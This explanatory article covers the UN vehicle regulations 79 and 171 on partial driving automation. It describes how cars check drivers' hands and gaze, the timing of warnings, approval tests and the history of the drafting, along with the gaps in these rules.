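# UN vehicle approval rules that require driver monitoring for partial automation

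## Type approval and the driver's role in partial automation

Partial automation usually means car systems that steer and control speed together, for long stretches, while a human driver supervises and stays responsible. In most of the world outside the United States, a manufacturer can sell a car with such a system only after a government body has certified the design, a procedure called type approval. The technical requirements come largely from regulations that governments negotiate at the United Nations. UN Regulation No. 79, on steering equipment, requires these cars to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel. UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers partial automation specifically and also requires them to check where the driver is looking.

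Under both regulations, the driver serves as a safeguard. An authority can certify a car that may make mistakes because the driver is supposed to be watching and able to correct them. This is why there is interest in driver monitoring, the sensors and software that assess whether the driver is still engaged in driving.

### What the driver remains responsible for

The engineering standard SAE J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and partial automation is Level 2. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), negotiated at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), keeps that classification. It uses its own term, driver control assistance system (DCAS), for hardware and software that together help a driver with steering and speed on a sustained basis. The system counts as Level 1 while it provides only steering or only speed control.

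Automated driving systems, at Levels 3 to 5, also steer and control speed for long stretches. On an uneventful motorway, a passenger might not be able to tell a Level 2 car from a Level 3 one. They differ in who must cope when something unusual happens. By definition, an automated system can manage every reasonably expected situation within its operational design domain (the roads and conditions the manufacturer designed it for) without further input from the driver. Its driver may therefore disengage, while a Level 2 driver must supervise continuously. EU law makes a similar distinction. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) defines an automated vehicle as one that can move for certain periods without continuous supervision, even if the driver may still have to step in.

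Under Regulation 171, the driver alone is always responsible for "dynamic control", which includes watching the road and planning manoeuvres as well as working the controls, even when the system initiates a lane change. The wording of the technical requirements reflects this. "Shall" means the system must always comply. "Shall aim to" marks requirements that the system may be unable to meet in some circumstances, such as avoiding a collision it has detected. "Shall be designed to" marks requirements that an assessor can verify more easily from the design than from the car's behaviour. Automated driving systems must meet a stricter standard. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the first global regulations for these systems, which the same UN forum adopted in June 2026, require them to drive at least as well as a competent human.

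The reliance on the driver is clearest in the treatment of traffic law. Regulation 171 accepts that a DCAS might not fully obey the road rules when it carries out a manoeuvre that it started or that the driver only confirmed, because those rules are complex and vary from country to country. The driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". This is a legal assumption about how drivers behave, and the monitoring requirements are meant to make it true often enough.

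### The overreliance problem

The drafters describe a problem with this assumption in the introduction to the regulation. The better the system, the more likely the driver is to trust it to work every time and to supervise it less closely over time, sometimes even mistaking it for full automation. A driver stays alert if the system drifts towards the kerb every few minutes, but has almost no reason to look up, and gets no practice at intervening, if it errs only twice a year. Improving the system can therefore weaken the supervision that is meant to cover its remaining faults. The introduction describes this as a potential risk and does not quantify it.

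The manufacturer must guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse and give drivers enough information to supervise the system. It should also keep terms that national authorities have judged misleading out of its advertising. The drafters placed no duties on drivers, and they conceded that neither the regulation nor an approval authority can guarantee that anyone reads or understands the instructions. The rules therefore rely mainly on monitoring. The car has to evaluate the driver's involvement continuously, warn a driver who seems disengaged, and eventually stop if the driver doesn't respond to the warnings.

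According to the regulation's introduction, a monitoring system looks for physical signs of disengagement and cannot at present directly assess "cognitive disengagement". A driver who faces the road while thinking about something else may well go undetected. The regulation defines "driver disengagement" as *the system's determination* that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene, so a daydreaming driver whom the camera has not caught is not disengaged in the legal sense. Whether monitoring keeps drivers able to respond is a separate, empirical question.

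### Who writes the rules

The regulations belong to a treaty of 20 March 1958, known as the 1958 Agreement. Its two purposes, according to its full title in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2019), are to adopt harmonised technical regulations for vehicles and to recognise one another's approvals. The states and organisations that have joined, called contracting parties, can each choose which regulations to apply. In November 2025, 61 of them applied Regulation 171 and 50 applied Regulation 79, according to *UN R171* (2025) and *UN R79* (2025) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks the negotiations.

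The parties meet as the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a permanent working party of UNECE still known by its old document code, WP.29. A specialist group under it, GRVA, does the detailed drafting on automated and connected vehicles, and has handed Regulation 171 to a task force on driver assistance. Governments vote, but industry takes part in the drafting. OICA, the international association of carmakers, and CLEPA, the European association of parts suppliers, regularly submit amendments, and a CLEPA expert presented the task force's report to GRVA in May 2026. The European Commission's *UN Regulations* page explains that the Commission votes for the EU after the member states' governments have fixed a common position in the Council.

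A proposal passes at WP.29 by a qualified majority of the parties present and voting (European Commission, 2025). Parties then have six months from receiving the text to give notice that they do not intend to apply the regulation, and those that give no notice are treated as consenting. The text of Regulation 171 went out to governments on 22 March 2024. No party gave such notice, so the regulation entered into force for all of them on 22 September (United Nations, 2024).

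Changes to a regulation follow a similar path. A small change is called a supplement, and a larger one is called a series of amendments, which is in effect a new version. The original version is numbered 00 and the next 01, and the first two digits of every approval number show which version the authority applied. UNECE's secretariat sent out the 01 series of Regulation 171 on 26 March 2025. None of the parties applying the regulation objected, and the United Nations (2025) recorded the series as binding on all of them from 26 September.

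The chair of the ADAS task force told GRVA's January 2026 session that each series of amendments adds new use cases and was not intended to repair safety deficiencies in the one before, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). The chair was replying to China's representative, who had asked about the frequent amendments and whether there was evidence that the earlier series had been safe enough, and to Norway, which had raised a similar question. GRVA's own chair said the group would welcome safety data from any delegation, which suggests that it did not have much. Norway liked the improved driver monitoring in the draft 02 series but had reservations about the rest, which it thought might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

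### Who applies them

Contracting parties test and approve cars through their own approval authorities, such as the RDW in the Netherlands, rather than at the UN. An authority may designate a technical service, an organisation that carries out tests or audits on its behalf. To get a DCAS approved, the manufacturer applies to one authority and submits a representative vehicle and documentation covering the system's basic design and its links to the rest of the car. The authority must check that the manufacturer has arrangements to ensure that production cars match the approved type. If the vehicle meets the requirements, approval "shall be granted", so an authority cannot refuse merely because it objects to partial automation. Each approved car carries a mark with the letter E and the number of the country whose authority granted the approval.

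The authority then informs the other parties that apply the regulation, and they accept the approval without repeating the tests. This mutual recognition saves manufacturers money, but it also allows a car to reach the roads of dozens of countries based on one authority's interpretation of a phrase like "effective measures". The parties have a shared database, DETA, for exchanging the paperwork. It contains roughly 153,300 approvals from 23 authorities, according to a status report on GlobalAutoRegs. In the EU, an approval under any UN regulation on the EU's compulsory list also counts as an EU approval.

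The United States relies on self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that a car meets the federal safety standards and no agency approves the design before sale. Regulators act afterwards, through investigations and recalls.

### How the two regulations developed

Regulation 79 is by far the older of the two, and most of it covers ordinary steering gear. The dates below come from United Nations treaty records and the amendment history on GlobalAutoRegs. Those for 2026 come from the Regulation 79 entry at GlobalAutoRegs (2026) and the secretariat's summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

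| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 December 1988 | Regulation 79 enters into force |
| 18 October 2018 | Its 03 series enters into force |
| 7 January 2022 | Its 04 series introduces an automatic emergency response for a driver who is incapacitated or does not react |
| 22 September 2024 | Regulation 171 enters into force, together with supplements to Regulation 79 that separate the scope of the two |
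| 26 September 2025 | The 01 series of Regulation 171 takes effect, with provisions for hands-off driving and for manoeuvres the car starts itself |
| March 2026 | WP.29 adopts a 05 series of Regulation 79, which opens steering approval to automated vehicles |
| June 2026 | WP.29 adopts the 02 series of Regulation 171, which extends both of the 01 series' additions, and a new UN regulation on automated driving |

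The 02 series cannot take effect until six months after the June session, in the last days of 2026 at the earliest.

### Which cars fall under which regulation

Regulation 79 divides automated steering into lettered categories, and the boundary with Regulation 171 runs between them.

| Category | What the steering does | Route to approval |
|---|---|---|
| A | Helps with parking and other low-speed manoeuvres | Regulation 79 |
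| B1 | Helps the driver keep the car in its lane | Regulation 79 |
| C | Makes a single manoeuvre, such as a lane change, on the driver's command | Regulation 79 |
| B2 | Keeps the car in its lane for extended periods without further input from the driver | Regulation 171, 01 series or later |
| D | Proposes a manoeuvre and makes it once the driver confirms | Regulation 171 |
| E | Chooses and makes manoeuvres for extended periods without asking | Regulation 171, 01 series or later |

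The last three rows are based on a rule summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* entry: a system with B2, D or E functions cannot get approval under Regulation 79 unless those functions are part of a DCAS that complies with Regulation 171. Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom pressed for the condition about the 01 series in January 2025. According to the summary of the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025), they did so because Regulation 171 contained the technical requirements for hands-free driving and system-initiated manoeuvres only from that version on. WP.29 adopted a supplement to this effect in November 2025 by 39 votes to none. A consultation draft from the Australian Department of Infrastructure instead treats B2, D and E steering as part of an automated driving system.

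The first three rows matter more for how far eye monitoring reaches. A car with B1 lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance to the vehicle in front, steers and controls speed together on a sustained basis, so the combination meets the definition of a DCAS. Yet paragraph 1.2 of Regulation 171 excludes steering functions approved under Regulation 79, "even when a system is exercising longitudinal control at the same time". The exclusion lapses only if the manufacturer declares the function to be part of a DCAS. According to a September 2023 proposal to GRVA, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, the reason is that carmakers should not need the new approval for "basic" lane keeping with cruise control just because it fits the definition. But where a car has a fuller DCAS that includes the basic function, the proposal says the authority should assess the whole together.

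A new car can still be approved with steering-wheel monitoring alone if its automated steering stays within categories A, B1 and C. Amendments to Regulation 79 that went to the June 2026 session, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, still provide for all three categories. The introduction to Regulation 171 sets out minimum requirements "for any DCAS", but manufacturers can largely choose whether the simplest systems that fit the definition fall under it. The overreliance argument partly supports this exemption, because drivers have more to correct when a system is cruder. That support weakens as basic lane keeping improves, because the exemption depends on the type of function, regardless of how well it works.

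In the EU, such a car must still have a drowsiness and attention warning and an "advanced driver distraction warning", because Regulation 2019/2144 requires both in motor vehicles whether or not they have automated steering. The definitions of these warnings do not tie them to the steering assistance or require the car to slow down and stop when the driver ignores them.

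## Regulation 79: checking for hands on the wheel

The steering categories in Regulation 79 come from a working group that began meeting in spring 2015. The group worked on "automatically commanded steering", in which the car's electronics initiate the steering. Until then the regulation had allowed this only for parking, at up to 10 km/h, and the group set out to allow it at road speeds.

Category A, the parking category, keeps the 10 km/h limit. Someone who parks a car by remote control must stay within 6 metres of it and operate the control continuously, and the car must stop at once if they let go. The rules for B1 lane keeping are much looser, since the car checks that someone is holding the wheel but may keep steering for a minute after they let go.

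### Why lane keeping had to be hands-on

The working group distinguished B1 from B2 by whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, though the definitions in the United Nations' 2018 text of the regulation don't mention hands. The group's session notes from early 2016, on GlobalAutoRegs, describe B1 as hands-on steering with a detection system and B2 as hands-off steering. At the same session, the European Commission asked how to handle systems that also had adaptive cruise control.

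The two categories need not differ in how well the car steers. To gain approval, a B1 car must pass a lane-keeping test in which it follows a curve while the driver applies no force to the wheel, at 80 to 90 per cent of the maximum sideways acceleration that the manufacturer has declared. In everyday use, the car must warn drivers who keep their hands off the wheel for long.

B1 became the legal form of Level 2 in Europe largely because it was the only lane-keeping category with any rules. The 02 series of amendments took effect on 10 October 2017 and set requirements for Categories A and B1. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 90/00* (2018) reproduces that version and shows that it left B2, C, D and E outside the regulation until someone wrote provisions for them. The 03 series added Category C a year later, but a Category C lane change can start only while B1 lane keeping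 is active. For B2, it added a paragraph containing only the word "Reserved". A manufacturer that wanted Regulation 79 approval for a car with continuous steering and speed control therefore had to combine B1 with adaptive cruise control, and so had to check for hands on the wheel.

Countries could reject new approvals under the older rules from 1 April 2018, and existing ones from 1 April 2021 if the new requirements affected the vehicle. *Hands Off Detection Requirements for UN R79 Regulated Lane Keeping Assist Systems*, a 2017 paper by Mousel and Treis, says that before the new requirements, lane keeping was "almost unregulated" and many cars allowed long periods of hands-off driving. Mousel and Treis wrote it for IEE, a Luxembourg company that makes steering-wheel sensors and stood to gain from the new rule.

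Requiring hands on the wheel made engineering sense because a B1 system has to hold its lane only up to the sideways acceleration that its manufacturer declares. For speeds between 100 and 130 km/h, this can be as low as 0.8 m/s². The radius of a bend equals speed squared divided by sideways acceleration, so at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) such a system need only handle bends with a radius of about 1,630 metres or more (36.1² ÷ 0.8). Even at the highest value a manufacturer may declare, 3 m/s², the limit is about 430 metres. On a tighter bend, the driver has to do the rest of the steering.

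The driver may get very little notice when the system reaches its limit. If nobody is steering, the car must warn the driver when a front tyre starts to cross the lane marking. An earlier draft had required the warning when the vehicle "is going to leave the lane". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to GRRF-82-09*, the industry associations CLEPA and OICA proposed the tyre wording in September 2016 because it was technically more specific. It is easier to measure, but on a plain reading it also allows a later warning. The 2018 text did require the system to keep assisting beyond its limit. Amendments published in 2022 allowed for cases where this might not be possible, under conditions that the manufacturer sets out in its safety concept.

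### The warning sequence

The hands-on check runs whenever B1 steering is active between 10 km/h (or the system's minimum speed, if higher) and the system's maximum speed. The times below are the latest the regulation permits. The distances assume a steady 130 km/h.

| Time since the driver let go | What the car must do | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | Show a picture of hands and a steering wheel | 540 m |
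| 30 seconds | Turn the hands or the wheel in the picture red, and sound a warning | 1,080 m |
| 60 seconds | Switch off lane keeping and start a different, emergency sound | 2,170 m |
| 65 seconds | Nothing more: the emergency sound may stop | 2,350 m |

The 60-second limit is set by counting 30 seconds from the start of the audible warning, so a car that sounds the warning early must also switch off its steering assistance early. Until April 2020, authorities could approve new models whose instrument displays could not show the picture in red.

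The warnings stop when the driver takes hold of the wheel. The B1 provisions don't limit how often a driver may let go again, and they don't require stronger warnings for a driver who does so repeatedly. The same regulation does require longer warnings for repeated corrective steering, which briefly nudges a drifting car back into its lane. If the driver isn't steering, the system must sound a warning at the second and third interventions within 180 seconds, and the third warning must last at least 10 seconds longer than the second.

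The drafters had considered tying the delay to speed. As GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for automated steering 'hand off the wheel' warning time* records, a draft from 2016 calculated the maximum delay before a warning as

t = 30 s × 130 / V

where V is the speed in km/h when the system detects that the driver has let go. Under this formula the car always covers the same distance before the warning, about 1,080 metres. The delay is 30 seconds at 130 km/h and 65 seconds at 60 km/h. Korea proposed replacing the 30 with 15, which halves the distance, and capping the delay at 180 seconds. The cap would have mattered only below about 11 km/h.

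The final rule uses the same 15-second limit as Korea's proposal but applies it at every speed. At 60 km/h, the first warning therefore comes within 250 metres, far sooner than under either version of the formula. At motorway speed, the final rule and Korea's proposal give the same result.

Category C is stricter because the car is about to move into another lane. The driver starts the procedure with the indicator. If nobody is holding the wheel, the car must show the hands-on warning within 3 seconds (108 metres at 130 km/h). It may begin to cross the lane marking only between 3 and 5 seconds after the driver's signal, and it must abandon the lane change if the driver's hands are still off the wheel at that point. Unlike B1, Category C is also restricted to roads that physically separate opposing traffic, have at least two lanes in each direction and ban pedestrians and cyclists.

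### How cars sense hands, and how drivers can fool them

Regulation 79 requires "a means of detecting that the driver is holding the steering control" and leaves the choice of sensor to the manufacturer, who must explain to the technical service how it works. Manufacturers use steering torque, capacitive sensing in the wheel rim, or both.

Torque sensing is cheap because most cars with electric power steering already have the hardware. The method in *Hands On/Off Detection Based on EPS Sensors* uses a model of the steering system to estimate how much of the twisting force comes from the driver. Software then applies a threshold and a time window to infer from that force whether the driver is gripping the wheel.

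Steering torque is least reliable as a sign of hands on the wheel when the driving is easy. On a straight, smooth road, an attentive driver with relaxed hands hardly turns the wheel and may get a hands-off warning while holding it. Mousel and Treis recount that BMW wanted a hands-off sensor for its traffic jam assistant, but existing torque sensors were not considered robust enough because they were unreliable at a standstill and on straight roads at low speed. IEE sold the alternative, so its account isn't neutral. But *Haptics based Multi-Level Collaborative Steering Control for Automated Driving* (Nakade, Fuchs and colleagues, 2022) also describes torque sensing as good at measuring active steering and limited at detecting that the hands are off.

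Relying on force also makes the sensor easy to fool. A weight attached to one side of the rim pulls constantly on the wheel. A 200-gram weight 18 centimetres from the centre exerts up to about 0.35 newton-metres (0.2 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.18 m), and software that checks only whether torque exceeds a threshold can register this as a hand. Whether a particular weight works depends on the threshold, which the B1 provisions don't set. A manufacturer could make the trick harder by checking for the small variations in torque that a hand produces, but the provisions don't require this.

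The sensor may miss a hand lying lightly across the top of the wheel because it produces too little torque, but the weight of a hand hanging from one side may be enough to register even if the driver is asleep.

Capacitive sensing detects contact directly. IEE's version is a flexible mat inside the rim. When someone touches the wheel, more current flows from the mat's electrode towards the vehicle's electrical ground. It works at a standstill and on a straight road, and a mat with several zones can distinguish a left hand from a right. A small plastic weight should affect it much less than it affects a torque sensor. A finger or a knee against the rim might still register as a proper grip, and Nakade and colleagues point out that contact doesn't confirm that the driver is actively steering. A car with both sensors could require contact and some sign of steering, but this would cause more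 false warnings for relaxed drivers. Neither sensor detects where the driver is looking.

### The approval test

The regulation's Annex 8 sets out a "hands-on test", in which the driver in fact takes their hands off. In the 2018 version it went as follows:

1. The test driver activates lane keeping on a track with markings on both sides of the lane, at 10 to 20 km/h above the system's minimum speed.
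2. The driver lets go of the wheel and leaves it alone until the system switches itself off. The track must allow at least 65 seconds of this.
3. The car passes if the picture appears within 15 seconds and the audible warning within 30, if both continue until the system switches off, and if it does so no more than 30 seconds after the audible warning began. The emergency sound must last at least 5 seconds.
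4. The driver repeats the test at 10 to 20 km/h below the system's maximum speed, or at 130 km/h if that is lower.

The manufacturer must also satisfy the technical service that the system meets the requirements at all speeds in between, and may do so with documents.

In November 2019 CLEPA and OICA proposed shortening the high-speed run. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, they argued that the car already demonstrates the whole sequence at low speed, so the high-speed run could end at the optical warning, which shows that the system has correctly detected that the driver's hands are off the wheel. WP.29 agreed, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Consolidated Revisions and Amendments* lists the change for both the 02 and 03 series in texts dated February 2021.

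The argument is reasonable for the electronics. Speed could affect whether a torque sensor detects that the driver has let go of the wheel, and the shortened run still checks this. The rest of the sequence is mostly a timer. The change also reduces the track needed at 130 km/h from 2.35 kilometres for a 65-second run to about 540 metres for a 15-second one. But the tester no longer has to observe lane keeping switching off at high speed, when an unresponsive driver would be in the most danger.

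A larger gap is that both runs test only the simplest kind of hands-off driving, in which a cooperative test driver lets go completely. The hands-on test includes no run with a weight on the rim, a knee against it or a hand hanging from one side. B1 systems must also pass an audit of their electronics under Annex 6, which the 03 series expanded. The technical service reviews the manufacturer's hazard analysis and validation results, and simulates a failure in at least one component. It could ask about misuse, but the required fault check wouldn't reveal the problem, because a torque sensor that registers the pull of a weight hasn't failed.

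### The debate over hands-off steering

While settling the rules for B1, the working group was also trying to write rules for B2. The main difficulty was that the car would no longer be able to check on drivers by detecting their hands on the wheel. CLEPA and OICA submitted a paper on keeping drivers "in/out of the loop" in June 2015, and in November the Japanese institute NTSEL and Toyota both contributed studies of how long drivers take to resume control.

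At the end of that month, the group agreed that Category E, in which the car chooses its own manoeuvres, should have a transition time of 4 seconds in normal operation and an immediate warning in emergencies. A car at 130 km/h travels 144 metres in 4 seconds. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, delegates weren't very worried about planned handovers, such as at the end of a suitable road, because the car would still be working perfectly. They thought timing was more critical after a sudden event or a system failure.

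In January 2016 Sweden suggested that B2 should have requirements similar to those for Category E, apart from overtaking, and Germany agreed. Hands-off lane keeping was therefore likely to face much stricter rules than hands-on lane keeping. By then, OICA had submitted work on how a car could recognise that its driver was available, as had the Netherlands and Sweden jointly. In April NTSEL submitted a study of drowsiness in drivers using automated steering, according to the United Nations' list of documents for that year.

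The draft B2 rules of 2017 show what the group meant by availability. According to Mousel and Treis, the car had to verify that the driver was in the seat. After more than 3 minutes without detected activity, the driver had to prove they were available by a positive action, such as briefly touching the wheel. At 130 km/h a car covers 6.5 kilometres in 3 minutes. An interval that long could make sense if the driver may only have to take over later, but it is useless if the driver is supposed to correct the car's mistakes as they happen.

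The draft was meant to cover both kinds of driver. Mousel and Treis thought a B2 car might be Level 2, 3 or 4. In January 2018 OICA was still submitting papers on B2 "with Level 2 and/or Level 3 automation". It had submitted scenarios for hands-off detection in September 2017, a month before the B1 check took effect.

In May 2018 Japan proposed provisions for a driver availability recognition system and rules for the car's request that the driver take over. In June industry sent comments, and the Korean testing institute KATRI presented a comparison of takeover times by demographics, driver behaviour and strength of warning. A single figure like 4 seconds is hard to defend if takeover time depends much on these factors.

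The United Nations' list for 2018 shows the work on B2 turning into work on automated lane keeping, and the group seems never to have voted B2 down. Germany proposed technical requirements for an "automated lane-keeping system" (ALKS) on 31 August, a working draft followed in October, and by the end of that month the industry associations were writing about a "B2/ALKS highway system". Automated lane keeping later got its own regulation, No. 157, for Level 3 cars.

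These papers' titles don't explain the turn, but the draft rules suggest a reason. Checking every few minutes that a driver is present and awake suits a Level 3 car, whose driver doesn't have to supervise. Hands-off Level 2 needed a way to check from moment to moment that the driver was supervising, and the group had not agreed on a method. CLEPA and OICA were still reporting on the status of interior cameras in August 2018. The B2 paragraph in Regulation 79 remained empty, and rules for hands-off supervised driving came only with Regulation 171.

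### What the rule assumed about attention

The B1 check was a response to visible misuse. Mousel and Treis describe online videos of drivers eating and drinking with both hands while the car steered, and in extreme cases leaving the driver's seat, despite warnings in the owner's manual. A sensor that detects when hands are off the wheel addresses this behaviour quite well. Drivers who are already holding the wheel can also override B1 steering without reaching for it first. The override must require no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 5 kilograms.

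Treating hands on the wheel as a sign of attention also assumes that people who hold the wheel watch the road, and nothing in the B1 provisions tests this. A driver can read messages for an entire journey with one hand on the wheel and never see a warning. Mousel and Treis cite the death of a Tesla driver in Florida in May 2016 as part of the background to the rule. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, found that the crash appeared to involve at least 7 seconds of distraction. Under the B1 sequence, even a driver with both hands off the wheel could be distracted for twice that long before the first picture appeared. The rule also took for granted that holding the wheel helps people respond in time, which is a question for experiments.

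The end of the sequence also relies on the driver reacting to a change in sound after ignoring 30 seconds of audible warnings. If the driver has fainted, the car stops steering even though the driver can't take over, and the 2018 text doesn't require it to slow down first. The 04 series later allowed an automated emergency response in such cases, and Regulation 171 requires an automatic stop.

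## Regulation 171: detecting inattention, warning the driver and stopping the car

Under Regulation 171, holding the wheel is no longer enough to count as paying attention. A driver who keeps one hand on it while reading messages should get a warning within 5 seconds of looking down. If they keep reading, the car must begin stopping itself within 18 seconds.

These limits come from paragraph 5.5.4.2 of the original version. According to the introduction in the UNECE text, the drafters wanted "technologically neutral" rules. The paragraph therefore sets time limits but leaves the choice of sensors and most of the thresholds to the manufacturer. The system may start assisting only if it can monitor the driver for disengagement and the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened.

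### What counts as disengagement

The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes at the same time. Drivers count as "motorically disengaged" only when they have taken both hands off the wheel. This rule sets no minimum grip or steering force, so torque and capacitive sensors have the same weaknesses here as under Regulation 79.

To monitor visual attention, the car must at least track the driver's gaze. It may use head position instead if it can't determine the gaze, or if head position shows sooner where the driver is looking, as when a driver turns round to talk to a child in the back seat. Drivers count as "visually disengaged" when they look away from every area currently relevant to driving. The manufacturer decides which areas are relevant and when, and outlines them in its documents for the approval authority. The road ahead would always be relevant, while a side window might become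 relevant at a junction.

The drafters decided only one case themselves, which is that the dashboard and instrument panel don't count as relevant areas. A driver who studies a map on the dashboard for 5 seconds should therefore get a warning, just like one who studies a phone. A head-up display, which projects information onto the windscreen, is harder to classify because the driver's eyes point towards the road while reading it and the paragraph doesn't mention such displays.

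The size of the relevant areas determines how much inattention the car can detect. If a manufacturer always counts the whole windscreen and both front side windows as relevant, drivers will get few false warnings, but the car won't detect a driver who is looking at the scenery. A narrow area around the lane ahead would allow it to, but would also trigger warnings for a driver who is watching a cyclist at the kerb. The regulation sets no minimum or maximum size, so much depends on how closely the authority questions the manufacturer's choice.

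A driver who has looked away counts as engaged again after looking back at a relevant area for a "sufficient duration depending on the situation", which must be at least 200 milliseconds. The eye rests on a single point for about that long when someone looks around. At 130 km/h the car travels 7 metres in that time. A driver who looked back that briefly might notice a vehicle ahead, but would struggle to judge whether it is slowing down.

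On its own, the 200-millisecond minimum would leave a large loophole. A driver could repeatedly look at a phone for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2 seconds, watching the road only 4 per cent of the time without ever reaching the basic 5-second limit that triggers a warning.

The manufacturer therefore must have a strategy for repeated short glances. The regulation suggests either requiring a longer look at the road before the driver counts as engaged again or issuing an eyes-on request immediately, but it doesn't say how many glances, over what period, should trigger either response. A manufacturer could instead give the driver a time allowance that runs down while they look away and refills at the same rate while they look back. If the allowance were 5 seconds, the driver in the example would have 0.4 seconds left at the start of the second glance and would get a warning 5.4 seconds after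 first looking down.

A separate provision covers drivers who provide no input for "prolonged periods". The car must be able to assess whether they are disengaged, for example by checking for drowsiness, and must take countermeasures if they are. The 2017 draft rules for hands-off steering set a limit of 3 minutes without detected activity, but Regulation 171 gives no figure. Though vague, this provision is the paragraph's main safeguard against drivers who keep their hands on the wheel and eyes forward but are no longer following the traffic.

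### How a camera estimates gaze

Manufacturers usually measure gaze with a small camera that faces the driver, often on the steering column or near the instrument panel or mirror. Light-emitting diodes beside it illuminate the driver's face so that the camera works at night. They emit near-infrared light, which people can't see, so it doesn't dazzle anyone.

Software finds the face in each image and locates points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It fits these points to a three-dimensional model of a head to calculate where the head is and which way it is facing. It then finds the pupil and the small, bright reflection of the diodes on the cornea, the clear front of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil shifts more than the reflection does, so the gap between them indicates how far the eye has rotated. Some systems replace part of this geometry with a neural network that estimates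 gaze directly from images of the eyes. In either case, the software projects a line from the eye into the cabin and checks which area of the car it crosses.

The line is never exact, because the direction a person sees in differs by a few degrees from the direction the eyeball points, and the difference varies between people. Researchers who use eye trackers in a laboratory correct for this by asking the person to look at a series of dots. A car has to work out the correction less intrusively, for instance from the fact that drivers look straight ahead most of the time.

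A 5-degree error moves the estimated gaze point by about 6.6 centimetres on a surface 75 centimetres away (75 × tan 5°). That could be enough to confuse the bottom of the windscreen with the top of the instrument panel, or the road with a phone held up at the top of the wheel.

Many sunglasses that look dark let near-infrared light through, so the camera can still record the driver's eyes quite clearly. Others block or reflect that light, and the eyes don't show up in the image. Even clear glasses can produce bright spots that resemble the reflection on the cornea.

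Sunlight also contains near-infrared, so a low sun from one side can overexpose half the face. Driving past a row of trees can make the brightness change faster than the camera adjusts. A hand on top of the wheel may block a camera on the steering column. Looking down is also hard to measure because the eyelids cover much of the pupil, so a driver reading something in their lap can look much like one whose eyes are closed.

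The regulation addresses some of these failures. If the car temporarily can't determine whether the driver is looking away, it must not steer out of its lane. It also can't use the option, described below, to delay the hands-on request while the driver's eyes are on the road. Tape over the lens should count as a sensor blockage, which the system must detect and respond to if it affects safe operation. The relevant paragraph doesn't define "temporarily", but since the system can't start without working monitoring, a long outage should arguably end its assistance.

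Opaque sunglasses may not trigger any of these restrictions, because the car can monitor the driver's head position instead of their eyes. It can then detect a driver who turns towards a passenger, but a driver who lowers only their eyes to a phone could appear to be looking at the road for as long as they wear the glasses.

A blank stare is a different kind of failure, because the camera can correctly measure that the driver's eyes are pointing at the road. The error lies in inferring what drivers notice from where they look, and better optics can't correct it.

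### The warnings

Every disengagement warning must guide the driver towards the action required, so an unexplained beep isn't enough. The car must also give priority to urgent warnings from other systems, such as automatic emergency braking.

A hands-on request can begin as a picture of hands on a steering wheel, without sound, much as in Regulation 79. An eyes-on request normally needs a visual signal and a second one, such as a sound or vibration, because a driver looking at the passenger seat won't see a message on the instrument panel. The manufacturer may leave out the second signal only if the car can ensure that the driver has seen the message.

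The direct control alert is an instruction to the driver to immediately take over the steering, or both steering and speed. Looking up is not enough to answer it, because the driver has to take over.

The table gives the latest time for each step when a driver looks away and doesn't look back. The distances assume a steady 130 km/h.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do | Distance travelled |
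|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Issue an eyes-on request | 180 m |
| 8 seconds | Make the request more intense, with sound or vibration | 290 m |
| 13 seconds | Issue a direct control alert | 470 m |
| 18 seconds | Begin the driver unavailability response | 650 m |

The last figure depends on a rule that the response must begin within 10 seconds of the first escalated warning. If a manufacturer uses all the time available, the driver has 5 seconds to react to the direct control alert.

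The regulation doesn't make clear whether the car should stop if the driver looks up during those 5 seconds but doesn't take over. The rule on stopping applies if the system determines that the driver "continue[s] to be disengaged", which may not describe a driver who is looking at the road again. But the introduction suggests the car should stop, since it describes a stop for drivers who have neither responded to the warnings nor taken "necessary control actions", and this driver hasn't answered the alert. Manufacturers could reasonably program this case differently.

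The same time limits apply at all speeds above 10 km/h. At 50 km/h, a car travels 69 metres in the first 5 seconds and 250 metres in 18 seconds. On a city street, even the first 69 metres may include a pedestrian crossing. At 10 km/h or less, the deadlines for the first hands-on and eyes-on requests don't apply, so a driver in a slow queue may be able to use a phone without getting a warning.

The limits for a driver who lets go of the wheel depend on whether the camera can confirm that they are still watching the road.

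| What the car must do | Latest time if it can't confirm this | Latest time if it can |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a hands-on request | 5 seconds (180 m) | 10 seconds (360 m) |
| Add sound or vibration | 15 seconds (540 m) | 20 seconds (720 m) |
| Begin the driver unavailability response | 25 seconds (900 m) | 30 seconds (1,080 m) |

Regulation 79 allows lane keeping to continue for 30 seconds after the driver lets go of the wheel before the first audible warning. Regulation 171 requires the car to have begun its stop by then, even on the slower of the two schedules described here.

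The slower schedule applies to drivers who are doing most of what the regulation requires. If a driver watches the road attentively but keeps their hands in their lap and ignores the requests for half a minute, the car starts to stop. In the original version, good visual attention gives the driver a delay of 5 seconds but doesn't replace holding the wheel. The drafters reserved paragraphs for hands-off driving and filled them in in the 01 series.

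The two schedules can also run together. Suppose the driver lets go of the wheel, watches the road for 9 seconds and then picks up a phone. The hands-on request is due immediately, at 9 seconds, because its extra time lasts only while the car can confirm that the driver is looking at the road. The eyes-on request is due at 14 seconds and its escalation at 17. The 10-second countdown to the stop starts at the first escalation, here that of the eyes-on request, so the stop must begin by 27 seconds. By then the driver has looked away for 18 seconds, the same as if their hands had never left the wheel.

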